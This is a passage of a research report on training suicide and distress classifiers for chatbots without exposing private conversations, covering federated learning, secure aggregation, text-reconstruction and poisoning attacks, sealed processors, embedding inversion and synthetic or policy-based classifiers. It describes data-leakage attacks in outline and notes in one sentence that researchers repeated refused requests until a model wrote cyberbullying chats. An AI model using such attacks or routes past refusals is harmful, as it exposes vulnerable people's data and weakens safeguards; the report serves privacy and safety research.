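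Phones take part only while they are charging and on Wi-Fi, and some lose their connection halfway through a round. Helplines have more reliable computers and more transcripts each, but they must first agree on a file format, a definition of risk and a contract. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21people who work on federated learning between institutions such as hospitals and banks for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. Projects most often failed in negotiations over costs, privacy and incentives. Interviewees consistently mentioned legal privacy requirements. Few saw slow communication as a major problem, although researchers have written a great deal about it.

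### Hiding each update in a sum

The server needs only the total of the updates, so participants can hide the individual ones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to do this for phones. Suppose two helplines have updates of 3 and 5 for some parameter. They privately agree on a random number, say 7. The first adds it and sends 10, and the second subtracts it and sends −2. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct sum, without receiving the 3 or the 5.

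With more participants, every pair agrees on its own random numbers, or masks. The real protocol draws masks from a large range and wraps the results around like a clock, so a masked update looks random. If a phone drops out, the masks it shared with others no longer cancel. Each phone therefore splits its secret keys into fragments in advance and sends them, encrypted, to the other phones. A large enough group of phones can then use the fragments to recover the missing masks. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, the protocol used 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unmasked.

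Small groups get little protection from this. The first helpline knows its own update was 3, so it can subtract that from the total of 8 and get the other's 5. With ten helplines, nine would have to work together to find the tenth's update.

### Recovering text from updates

An update can reveal which words appear in a participant's conversations. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token, and in many models, training changes the input rows only for tokens that occur in the text. If the row for "rota" changes, a conversation used in training contained that word.

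Attackers can now recover whole sentences, not just words, even when they see only an average of the participants' updates. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant, which could be one of the helplines. The attacker subtracts its own update from the average and lists the tokens the others used. It then assembles these into candidate sentences, using the update and how fluently the sentences read as guides. For each candidate, it computes the change that training on that sentence would have caused and checks whether the average contains it. It subtracts the changes caused by confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process.

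In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 short film-review sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and made no false identifications. The first pass found 51, and seven more passes found the other 49. With 512 sentences, the attacker recovered a little over 40%, and with much larger totals it recovered almost none. The full attack works only on one family of model designs. It also relies on the model learning to predict each next word, so it would not work unchanged on a classifier that learns to predict only a verdict.

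*TIGER* (2026), by Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, is closer to the case of a safety classifier. The attacker is a server that can read one participant's update because there is no secure aggregation. The researchers attacked a 300-million-parameter model as it learned to sort Wikipedia passages into two classes. When the update came from a single 16-token passage, the attack scored 91% for matching tokens. With 16 passages in the update, it still scored 60%, although more tokens were in the wrong order. Lightweight fine-tuning methods such as LoRA are not a reliable defence either, since *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reconstructs text from updates made with several of them.

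Adding random noise to the updates helps, but its effect is easy to overestimate. A tiny amount reduced the attack of Kalikman and colleagues on the two-class model to about 20% when the update covered four or more passages, roughly what an older and much weaker attack scored. On a larger model that predicts text, the attack still scored 71% on single passages with 100 times as much noise, a level that hardly affected the model's accuracy. The best earlier attack had recovered nothing from that model once any noise was added, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model was safe. The sentence-stealing attack also failed at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried, though clipping the updates did not affect it. A better attack may well succeed at the lower of those noise levels.

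### Why a sum still needs noise

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update in a sum, which works only if the others' updates cover the same parameters. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) give an example with four users, where the last quarter of the update is all zeros for everyone but one. The sum in that quarter is that user's own update, so the server can tell exactly when the user changes a single record. They show that large neural networks almost never meet the conditions under which a sum would protect everyone without added noise.

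Unusual conversations are the most exposed. If the nurse's transcript is the only one at any helpline that mentions a burns ward, the other helplines contribute nothing to the rows for those words.

Differential privacy closes this gap if the developer clips the contributions and adds enough noise. Hiding each participant's entire contribution works when the participants are phones, but with ten helplines the noise required would also hide most of what the classifier could learn from each one. Each helpline should instead run DP-SGD on its own transcripts, with the individual caller as the unit of privacy.

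All this assumes that the server follows the rules. According to work that *HE-OFT* (2026) cites, a dishonest server can alter the parameters it sends out so that participants return word-for-word copies of their own data, even through secure aggregation. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that these attacks are not a serious threat in practice if participants run statistical checks on the parameters before they start training. That is plausible for a group of helplines with a technician to run the checks, but phone users would have to rely on software that probably comes from the company running the server.

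### How well federated moderation works

In *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022), Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues ran an early test on harmful tweets. They divided a public dataset among simulated users, trained a small classifier by federated averaging and tested it on tweets of which 8% were harmful. With 50 users who each had 1,000 tweets, half of them harmful, the AUC was 0.83. It was still about 0.81 with only ten users, or with 100 tweets per user. The classifier did worse when a smaller share of each user's tweets was harmful.

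| Harmful share of each user's tweets | AUC, federated | AUC, trained in one place | Recall on harmful tweets, federated | Precision on harmful tweets, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 77% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 50% | 82% |

Federated training therefore reduced accuracy more when harm was less common. Even 10% is 200 times the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which is 0.05%. The figures in the first row imply a false-positive rate of about 10%. At a base rate of 0.05%, that classifier's precision would be about 0.4%.

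Leonidou and colleagues also added differential privacy for each of 628 simulated users. The AUC was 0.85 without differential privacy, 0.80 at ε = 5 and 0.75 at ε = 3. At ε = 1.5, it was about a fifth lower than without differential privacy, and stricter settings made training unstable.

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), by Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, is closer to the case of the helplines. It uses posts from 50 servers of Mastodon, a social network whose servers have separate owners, many of them volunteers. Each server trained a model on just 128 labelled posts, then averaged it with the models of two other servers that had similar trending hashtags. Detection of harmful content was measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes' scores. The result was 0.63 when servers trained alone and 0.71 when they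 worked together, a gain of 12.69%. With randomly chosen partners, the gain was 9.52%.

Servers with fewer labelled posts gained more from having more partners. Going from two partners to ten raised the score by almost 20% when each server had 16 posts, and by 4% when each had 128. A charity with fifty transcripts might benefit in the same way. However, the posts were public, about 7.5% of them were harmful, and the servers sent their parameters directly to their partners without secure aggregation.

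The labels came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, so all the servers started with the same definition of harm. When half of them used a stricter threshold for calling a post harmful, the others lost only about 3%. When Bin Zia and colleagues reversed the labels on a quarter of the servers, the rest still did better than they would have alone, but with half reversed they did worse. Real helplines won't disagree that much, but one may count any mention of suicide as a positive while another counts only a stated plan. They would need to agree on a definition before training.

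### Why typing is an easier problem

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, provides the best evidence that federated learning can work on a very large scale. Xu and Zhang (2024) reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that more than 30 typing models were in use across more than 15 countries. All had differential privacy guarantees covering each user's data, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, and two used secure aggregation. By July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that learned from users' data combined federated learning with differential privacy, according to Xu and Zhang (2025) in *Synthetic and federated*.

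The strictest guarantee required a very large number of phones. More than 12,000 took part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone could join more than twice, so at least 12 million phones contributed. A messaging app could reach that many, but a helpline network would have far fewer.

Next-word prediction also has an advantage over crisis detection because no one has to label its training examples. The user types the correct answer a moment later. Nothing that follows a message on a phone shows as clearly whether its writer was in danger.

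### Who labels a crisis on a private phone?

One way to get labels is to ask the user. For *FedTherapist*, Shin, Yoon and colleagues (2023) recorded what 46 people typed and said on their phones over ten days, then gave them a standard depression questionnaire. Their best model, which used text from both typing and speech, reached an AUC of 0.775. But a questionnaire labels a person over a period, and doesn't show which conversation was a warning sign. People in acute danger may not answer truthfully, or at all. The researchers also had to collect everyone's text centrally to test the system, even though it was designed for federated training.

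*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025), a paper on child grooming, proposes using reports from users as labels. Reports would give real positives, but a child who trusts the groomer has no reason to report the conversation. An existing classifier on the phone could supply the labels instead, as in one part of the design by Leonidou and colleagues, but the new classifier would then learn the old one's mistakes.

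Conversations are easier to label at helplines than on phones, because a counsellor has already read or heard each one and can record a judgment about it. This is probably the strongest reason to try federated training among institutions before phones.

Phones also have too few positive examples. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so if the server picks 10,000 users at random, about 15 will have had one that week. The other phones will train only on harmless examples, and each will push its copy of the classifier towards never raising a flag. Chehbouni and colleagues deal with this by sending every phone a small, balanced set of public examples along with the model. This helps training get started, but public examples can teach the classifier only about the kinds of cases that are already public.

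The 9,985 phones without a positive example have to send updates too, to hide the 15 that have one. Asking only those 15 would be more efficient, but the server can identify which phones reply even when it can't read their updates, so a reply would reveal that the phone's owner had been in crisis.

### Debugging and sabotage

A developer whose classifier suddenly flags too many people would normally read some of the false alarms. In federated training the developer can't, because the conversations stay with the participants. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that even basic descriptive statistics may require another computation spread across the participants. If one helpline had accidentally swapped its positive and negative labels, the developer might notice only that the shared classifier had become worse. Each helpline could test the classifier on its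 own transcripts and report the number of errors, which would show the developer which helplines to investigate but not the cause of the errors.

A participant may also cause errors deliberately. Someone who grooms children could install the app and teach the classifier to ignore his methods by labeling his own conversations as harmless. A server can look for updates that differ sharply from the rest, but *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation prevents it from seeing individual updates. Discarding unusual updates would be risky even without secure aggregation, because the few phones with conversations about a real crisis probably send them too.

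Sabotage can also threaten privacy. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments in which one malicious participant out of ten made the shared language model leak secrets from the others' data. The model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The attack targeted models that generate text, and a classifier that returns only a score would give the attacker much less information.

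For most chatbots, however, the conversations are already on the company's servers. Training on the nurse's phone would avoid putting another copy in a training file, but the company would still have the original. Federated learning makes more sense for encrypted messaging apps, for chatbots that run entirely on the user's device, and for several companies or helplines that can't show one another their records. Phones also limit the size of the classifier. A model with seven billion parameters would not load on the phones that Shin and colleagues tested, and in 2025 Xu and Zhang still described training large language models on phones as a strain on current systems.

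### Sealed processors and secure research rooms

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose memory is not supposed to be readable, even by the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program running inside. A helpline can check this statement, then encrypt its transcripts so that only that program can decrypt them, and send them. The transcripts leave the helpline's computers, but nobody at the other end can read them if the protection works.

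Training inside a sealed processor avoids several of the problems with federated training. The program can pool all the positives, put equal numbers of positives and negatives in each batch and train a model too large for a phone, and nobody outside sees individual updates. Xu and Zhang expect such environments to allow much larger models with privacy that outsiders can verify. But the helplines have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed processors, for instance by measuring how long operations take. Someone also has to check that the program is harmless, because the chip's signature only proves which program is running. The conversations need labels before they go in, and the finished classifier can still reveal whether a particular conversation was in its training data unless the program trains it with differential privacy.

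A secure research room relies on supervision instead. Approved outsiders bring their code to the data and work on a controlled system, and staff check whatever they want to take away. The British secure data environments mentioned earlier work roughly this way for health records. If the rules let the outsiders read conversations, they can label difficult cases and investigate false alarms, which is very hard to do with federated training. In a stricter version, they write code using artificial conversations, and staff run it on the real ones. For a chatbot company that already holds the records, a research room is simpler than federated training and lets a university work on the records without receiving any files.

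The users then depend on the outsiders' honesty and the staff's checks. Staff can read through a table of error rates, but not a trained classifier. A classifier with 300 million parameters takes up about 600 megabytes, while 2,000 conversations of 1,500 words each fit into less than 20 megabytes. A dishonest researcher could hide all of the text in the last digits of the parameters without noticeably affecting the classifier. The safest rule is to release only the error rates, unless the staff have trained the classifier themselves with code they have inspected.

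### Why embeddings don't hide the text

Helplines might consider sharing embeddings instead of transcripts. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. A classifier can learn from embeddings almost as easily as from words, and nobody can read them by eye.

Software can turn embeddings back into text, however. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Their program embeds each guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and corrects the guess until the two embeddings nearly match. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to restore word for word, and the attacker needs access to the model that made the embeddings. Participants in a joint project would normally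 have that access, because they all have to use the same model.

Federated training can expose embeddings too. Shin and colleagues got their best results by leaving the language model on the phone unchanged and training only a small classifier on its embeddings. They considered this more private than training the whole model, but acknowledged that an attacker might recover the embeddings from the updates and then the text from the embeddings.

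Phones can add noise to embeddings before using them, which is one of the three kinds of protection that Chehbouni and colleagues tested. They used a relaxed form of differential privacy whose guarantee gets weaker as two texts get further apart in meaning. It can hide which of two similar complaints about a rota the nurse wrote, but is less able to hide whether she wrote about her rota or about ending her life. A recipient can learn which of those two subjects she wrote about without recovering her words, because any embedding good enough to train a distress classifier is also good enough to run one on.

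## Can invented conversations replace real ones?

Federated training, sealed processors and research rooms all still need real conversations. A developer can avoid that need by training on invented conversations, which draw on no private record. An attacker who proves that an invented conversation was in the training data has exposed nobody. The developer can therefore store the text anywhere, let anyone label it and publish the finished classifier. However, a generator that has learned from private chats can leak them, as the next section discusses. A crisis charity with fifty transcripts could have five thousand invented ones within days, but it would be much harder to find out whether a classifier trained on them recognises real people in danger.

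### From a definition to a training file

Suppose the charity wants positive examples of people who hint at suicide without mentioning it, as the nurse did. Most projects follow roughly these steps.

1. Definition. Clinicians write down what counts as a positive. For Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, self-harm risk includes indirect suicidal thoughts and questions about methods, but not "I'm drowning in work".
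2. Subtypes. Someone splits the category into concrete forms, such as "puts affairs in order before a date". Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *SynSym*, had GPT-4o do this for symptoms of depression. It produced about 18 subtypes per symptom, which the researchers then edited.
3. Scenarios. A clinician sketches a case: a bereaved night-shift worker who jokes a lot, mentions in her fifth message that she has given her dog away, and never says why. Lompo (2026), who built a distress classifier for a youth chatbot, drew such details from lists of personas, teenage slang and sources of stress.
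4. Role-play. One language model plays the worker and another plays the assistant, without access to the scenario. Each run gives a different conversation.
5. Softening. A model rewrites some conversations so that the signs are weaker. Perhaps the neighbour is only looking after the dog for the weekend. This produces near misses, which the classifier needs as negatives.
6. Labelling. Another model labels each message, and experts check the labels. When Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, had two people review GPT-3.5's labels on invented posts, they changed 10% of them.
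7. Cleaning. The developer deletes stray phrases such as "Sure, here is a conversation" and removes near-duplicates, for instance by comparing embeddings. Otherwise a model that keeps coming back to the same dog could fill the file with it.

### MindGuard

Farinhas and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sword Health, built a classifier that labels each user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. They separate the two kinds of harm because clinicians have different duties for each. A threat against an identifiable person may oblige a clinician to protect that person or report the threat, while a suicidal patient needs a safety plan. The safe category includes a lot of painful material, such as depression without suicidal thoughts and accounts of past trauma.

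The team wrote about 300 scenarios with clinical experts, most of them allowing 6 to 10 messages from the user. The language model GLM-4.6 played the patients, and two chatbots tuned for mental-health conversations played the therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled every user message by majority vote over five attempts. The team used the resulting 5,812 messages, 38% of them unsafe, to fine-tune two existing safety classifiers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

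GLM-4.6 read each whole conversation before labelling it, but the finished classifier sees only what came before the current message. A confession near the end could therefore change the label of an earlier message. That might teach the classifier to detect early signs, or to flag harmless remarks that happened to come before a confession.

For the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a chatbot, and three others labelled the messages. The 67 conversations contain 1,134 user messages, of which the labellers finally judged 3.7%, or about 42, unsafe. They were unanimous on 94.4% of messages and disagreed on about 64, more than the number they judged unsafe.

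| Classifier | AUC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

At 90% recall, MindGuard made about half as many false alarms as the best general classifier. The test set has only 42 unsafe messages, from 17 conversations. 90% recall means missing four of them, so the threshold depends on a handful of difficult messages. At the test set's base rate, MindGuard 8B would have a precision of about 53%. If 0.05% of messages were unsafe, which is OpenAI's estimate for suicidal messages on ChatGPT, its precision would be 1.4%.

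Farinhas and colleagues also ran 145 scripted crises five times each against several chatbots. When GLM-4.6 was the chatbot, it carried on without a safety response in 25.1% of conversations. Adding MindGuard 4B cut this by 70%, to 7.6%, while the best general classifier cut it by 44%. But GLM-4.6 also wrote the patients' lines and the labels in the training data, and judged the outcomes. If it doesn't treat giving away a dog as a sign of suicide risk, it will rarely write patients who do this, will label it safe, and won't count it as a missed crisis. The psychologists' test set is better evidence because people wrote and labelled the messages.

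### High scores on easy messages

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), the health company Verily tested its crisis filter on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half were crisis messages, with 100 in each of nine categories: abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixed cases. The filter is a language model that follows detailed clinical instructions and was not trained on these messages. For an outside test, Verily used 794 messages about mental health that people had written for an NVIDIA safety dataset, half of them crisis messages.

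| Filter | Recall, simulated | False-positive rate, simulated | Recall, NVIDIA set | False-positive rate, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo filter | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's recall held up on the outside messages, but its false-positive rate was about 18 times as high as on the simulated ones. The simulated negatives probably explain much of the increase. They were about appointments, insurance, lab results and the like, so a filter that flagged any sign of unhappiness would have done well on them. The simulated crisis messages were easy too, since 91% stated the risk outright. Two clinicians agreed on almost every label (κ = 0.99, where 1 is perfect), which is rare for real distress.

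The choice of test greatly affects how useful the filter looks. Nelson and colleagues project a precision of 72% if 2% of messages are crises. With the false-positive rate from the NVIDIA set, precision would be about 12%. They conclude that people must check the alerts.

A failure on simulated messages is still informative, because a filter that misses a plain "I want to kill myself" in an invented message will very probably miss it from a real person. Simulated messages can also reveal gaps in coverage. The recall of OpenAI's moderation model ranged from 10% to 92% across Verily's categories, partly because the two sets of categories differ. Developers can also rerun the same messages after every update to check that nothing has broken. But a high score doesn't establish how many real crises a filter will catch, and the frequency of false alarms on insurance questions doesn't show how often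 they will occur with bereaved people.

### Classifiers trained on real crisis chats

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (2025), used real chats from krisenchat, a German helpline for young people. Three trained raters sorted 1,348 sessions into those with no suicidal content, those with suicidal thoughts, and those with a method, a definite intention or an attempt. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337. Its AUC, averaged over the three classes, was 0.89.

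The classifier recognised almost all the non-suicidal sessions. It correctly classified 65% of the sessions with suicidal thoughts and 72% of the most serious ones, and most of its errors confused these two levels with each other. Such errors matter less when the classifier is used to show a helpline banner than when it is used to decide whether to call an ambulance.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Thomas and colleagues copied sessions from the rarer classes until the test set had 420 entries, so some sessions count more than once. They also stopped training when accuracy on the test set stopped improving, which lets the test set influence the model. MindGuard's higher AUC of 0.98 does not show that invented data is better, because telling safe from unsafe is easier than grading severity.

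Real helpline records include outcomes, which invented conversations cannot have. *Text Psychometrics* describes a model trained on 3,500 conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service. In half of them, the service had started an emergency intervention because the texter was in immediate danger. An invented texter is never in danger, so nobody can check an invented conversation's label against what happened next.

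But helpline chats also differ from chatbot conversations. Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing, in that order, so the transcript usually contains a direct answer. A chatbot may never ask, and the nurse only wanted to complain about her rota. A classifier trained on helpline chats could miss her, as could one trained on explicit invented messages, because both learn mostly from explicit statements.

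### Real, invented and mixed training data

The fairest way to compare real and invented text is to train the same model on each separately and on both together, then test all three versions on real text. Ghanadian and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about suicide, and Kang and colleagues with three sets of posts about symptoms of depression. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

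| Real test posts | Trained on real | Trained on invented | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, suicidal or not | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Reddit, symptoms described directly | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Reddit, long personal stories | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Twitter, often figurative | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Classifiers trained only on invented text scored 3 to 9 points lower than those trained only on real text, while those trained on both scored slightly higher. In the suicide test, the mixture used only about 30% of the real training posts. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025) also found that combining the two worked best for cyberbullying, followed by real data alone, with invented data close behind.

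The gap on Twitter is larger than it looks. Before testing the model trained only on invented text, Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tweets in plainer, more clinical terms, because their generator had left out figurative language. A live classifier would have to handle the original tweets. In the suicide test, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.72, much further than F1 did. When that happens, the extra mistakes are usually false alarms, which matter most when true cases are rare.

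However, many developers don't have suitable real data and would otherwise borrow someone else's. Kang and colleagues' model trained on tweets scored 0.41 on the Reddit posts with direct descriptions, and the one trained on long stories scored 0.44. The model trained on invented text scored 0.78. The invented text had an advantage because the researchers took its symptom definitions from the same Reddit dataset, but a gap of more than 0.3 is hard to explain by that alone.

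Invented text can also cover people who seldom appear in a dataset. Ghanadian and colleagues took 23 risk factors from the psychology literature and generated posts about all of them, including racism, dementia and the stigma that sexual minorities face. Their topic-finding software had found few or no suicidal posts on many of these in three Reddit datasets. (It also found none about the death of a loved one, so it probably missed some.)

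None of these comparisons uses private conversations. Language models were probably trained on a lot of Reddit posts, so they may imitate Reddit users better than they imitate people talking privately to a chatbot. Lompo comes closer, training a classifier on invented conversations and testing it on 94 real ones about young people's mental health. The classifier caught 37 of 42 high-risk conversations and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 52, a false-positive rate of 15%. Lompo argues that the five misses were borderline and that true recall may be higher. That may be so, but a fair recount would also check the 37 successes for borderline cases.

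### When the classifier learns the style

A classifier may learn how its examples are written instead of what they mean. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm detector on 40,000 posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. The detector caught 96% of the self-harm posts in the test set, but 70% after a language model paraphrased them. Some of that drop may be due to lost content, since in one published example the paraphrase left out the sentence in which the writer describes feeling alone.

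Then they tried the detector on 20,000 entries from internal logs of prompts and chatbot replies. Their percentages imply that it found 32 of 89 self-harm entries and raised 74 false alarms. The researchers retrained the detector after adding log entries it had wrongly flagged to the training data as a "neutral" class. The new version found 83 of the 89, with 18 false alarms.

The examples added from the logs were all harmless, so a developer may be able to improve a classifier considerably without collecting more real crisis conversations. However, the test favored the new version, because the added examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, and the benchmark kept only entries on which five annotators agreed, which removed the unclear cases.

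A developer who trains a classifier on invented positives also needs invented negatives, and preferably a few real positives. If every positive came from a language model and every negative came from a person in the company's own logs, the classifier could get a perfect training score by recognising machine-written prose. It would then miss real people in crisis, because they don't write like a language model.

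### What generating models get wrong

Language models tend to avoid blunt words. Kang and colleagues found that their generator replaced explicit mentions of suicide or self-harm with phrases like "I wish to disappear". They therefore required half of the examples to use clinical language, but people in distress may not use that language either. They also had a model score how well each example matched its symptom, and deleted the poor matches. This improves the labels, but it can remove examples whose hints are too subtle for the scoring model to detect. Two psychiatrists gave the remaining examples average ratings of 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5, so nearly all were clear cases.

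Some models refuse to write harmful text. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared invented cyberbullying chats with chats that teenagers had acted out. The people who generated the invented chats had repeated each refused request until the model complied. GPT-4o's chats were too mild and Grok-2's too aggressive. Llama 3.3's were closest to the teenagers' but blurred the differences between bullies, victims and their supporters. Developers who choose a generator are therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how severe the harm in their training data will be.

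Invented conversations also take a different emotional course. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compared them with 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations in which Black texters talked about grief. When real texters expressed a negative emotion, they moved directly to a positive one 14.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for invented texters. The real conversations were spread almost evenly over five patterns, such as early relief and late recovery. When two models played the two roles, 64% of conversations ended in unresolved high distress, partly because of the rule for ending them. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) also found that simulated patients stayed emotionally stable while real users' feelings shifted. A classifier trained on whole invented conversations could learn to expect steady despair and overlook someone who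 thanks the chatbot, makes a joke and then brings up Friday again.

Dialect can also cause labelling errors. In Gong and colleagues' study, one texter wrote in African American Language about feeling alone, hiding it from the children and being understood only by a son. The labelling model classified the message as hopeful. Adding slang to the generator's instructions would not correct that label, because the labelling model misinterprets the dialect.

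In simpler pipelines, the label comes straight from the prompt, and no model reads the text to label it. If the prompt asks for a conversation with a suicidal teenager and the generator writes an ordinary complaint about school, the complaint is still labelled as suicidal. Having a model label the text in a separate step catches many of these errors, but if that model is the generator itself or comes from the same company, it probably has the same weaknesses.

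### Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer can also do without training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of openly released models that read a policy together with a message or chat, reason about whether the policy covers it, and give a verdict with an explanation. The developer can change the definition of risk by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the method for new or subtle harms, and for developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier. Verily's filter works much the same way.

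This approach is very attractive for rare and private harms. The charity could write two pages on indirect signs of suicide and have a working classifier that afternoon, with no crisis conversations to protect. If the classifier flags grieving people, a clinician can read its reasoning and add a sentence about grief to those pages. The drawbacks are speed and cost, because a large model has to reason about every message.

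Accuracy is harder to judge. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the two models scored 46.3% and 43.6% on an internal test of accuracy across several policies, slightly above the much larger GPT-5 at 43.2%. On the MindGuard test set, the larger model performed respectably, but the smaller one had to flag 82% of safe messages to reach 90% recall. That may partly be because Farinhas and colleagues scored it by the probability of the word "unsafe" in its answer. A model that has already reached a verdict through reasoning may put that probability close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

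Written rules can also guide a language model to generate text for training a small, fast classifier. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (2024) describes this approach for remarks that stigmatise people, for which the developers had no ready dataset. They had a language model write examples based on a list of stigmas from the psychology literature, then labelled them by hand. Kang and colleagues needed only the names and short descriptions of 14 symptoms.

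All of this depends on the quality of the rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026), which introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, describes defining teenagers' risks precisely as one of the biggest challenges developers face. A policy that mentions only suicidal statements will not cover the nurse. Adding people who give away a pet before an anniversary might fix that, but whoever writes the policy has to know that this happens.

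Clinicians know many such signs from their patients, but they have had less chance to learn how people behave with chatbots. Few would have thought to write a scenario like Allan Brooks's month of delusions before it happened. MindGuard's simulated patients also usually stop after ten messages. Someone had to read real conversations like Brooks's before anyone could describe the pattern in a policy or ask a model to imitate it.

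## Can synthetic conversations be made from real ones with a privacy guarantee?

A language model trained on real crisis conversations could write new ones that show the same patterns, including patterns no clinician has thought to describe. The developer would train the classifier on the synthetic conversations and keep the real ones private. But language models sometimes repeat their training data, and a synthetic conversation that mentioned a burns ward and a lost boat would still expose the nurse.

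In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much a generator without a DP guarantee leaks about its training data when the attacker sees only the text it writes. They added test texts, called canaries, to a set of film reviews and a set of news articles. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each set and had it write a synthetic set of the same size. The attacker counted how often each word followed another in the synthetic text, then checked whether a canary's word pairs were more common there than in the output of four reference models.

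With ordinary reviews and articles as canaries, each repeated 12 times in the training data, the attack on the synthetic text had an AUC of 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news. An attacker who could query the generator itself reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99, so releasing only the text is safer than releasing the model. In another comparison, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data before the text exposed it as much as the model did.

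Searching the output for copied sentences would not have revealed the leak. On average, about five of a canary's 47 four-word sequences appeared in the artificial reviews, compared with four when the model had never trained on that canary. The attack relied on small shifts in how often pairs of words occurred.

Strings of improbable words were the easiest canaries to detect in the model itself, but they left almost no trace in its output, because a model asked for a film review doesn't write gibberish. The canaries most exposed in the output began like a normal review and then turned strange. The nurse's message is a little like these, since it starts as a complaint about a rota. But she wrote it only once, and one copy would leak much less than 12 copies. A developer who duplicates scarce positive examples before training the generator loses that protection.

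### Three places to add the noise

Differential privacy can limit this leakage in the generator's training, in its choice of each word, or in the selection of finished texts.

**DP fine-tuning** adds the noise during training. The developer puts a short label, such as "distress, indirect", in front of each real conversation and uses DP-SGD to train a pre-trained model to write the conversation that follows the label. The trained model can then write new conversations from the label alone. Generating more conversations doesn't raise ε.

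**Private prediction** leaves the model as it is. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) describes a version developed at Google. The program puts each private text into its own prompt, asking for a similar text, and runs all the prompts in parallel. For each prompt, the model scores every possible next word. The program limits these scores, averages them across the prompts and picks a word at random, favouring those with high averages. It then adds that word to every prompt and repeats the process.

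Suppose one prompt can change a word's score by at most 10 and the program averages 1,000 prompts. The nurse's conversation can then move any average by at most 0.01, which changes a word's probability by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%. Each word therefore adds 0.02 to ε, and a 200-word message can bring it to 4. A second message from the same prompts could add another 4. A message from a different thousand conversations would not raise the total, because no conversation is in both batches.

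Language models normally pick words at random, so the method needs little extra noise. Bie and Syed also reduce the privacy loss on predictable words. A second model, given only the synthetic text written so far, suggests each word, and the program incurs the full privacy loss only when the predictions from the private prompts differ from that suggestion.

**Private Evolution** needs even less access to the model.

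1. A language model writes a pool of candidate texts from a general prompt, without access to any private text.
2. The program computes an embedding of every candidate and every private text.
3. Each private text votes for the candidate closest to it.
4. The program adds random noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
5. The language model rewrites each winner in several ways, the new versions join the pool, and the voting starts again.

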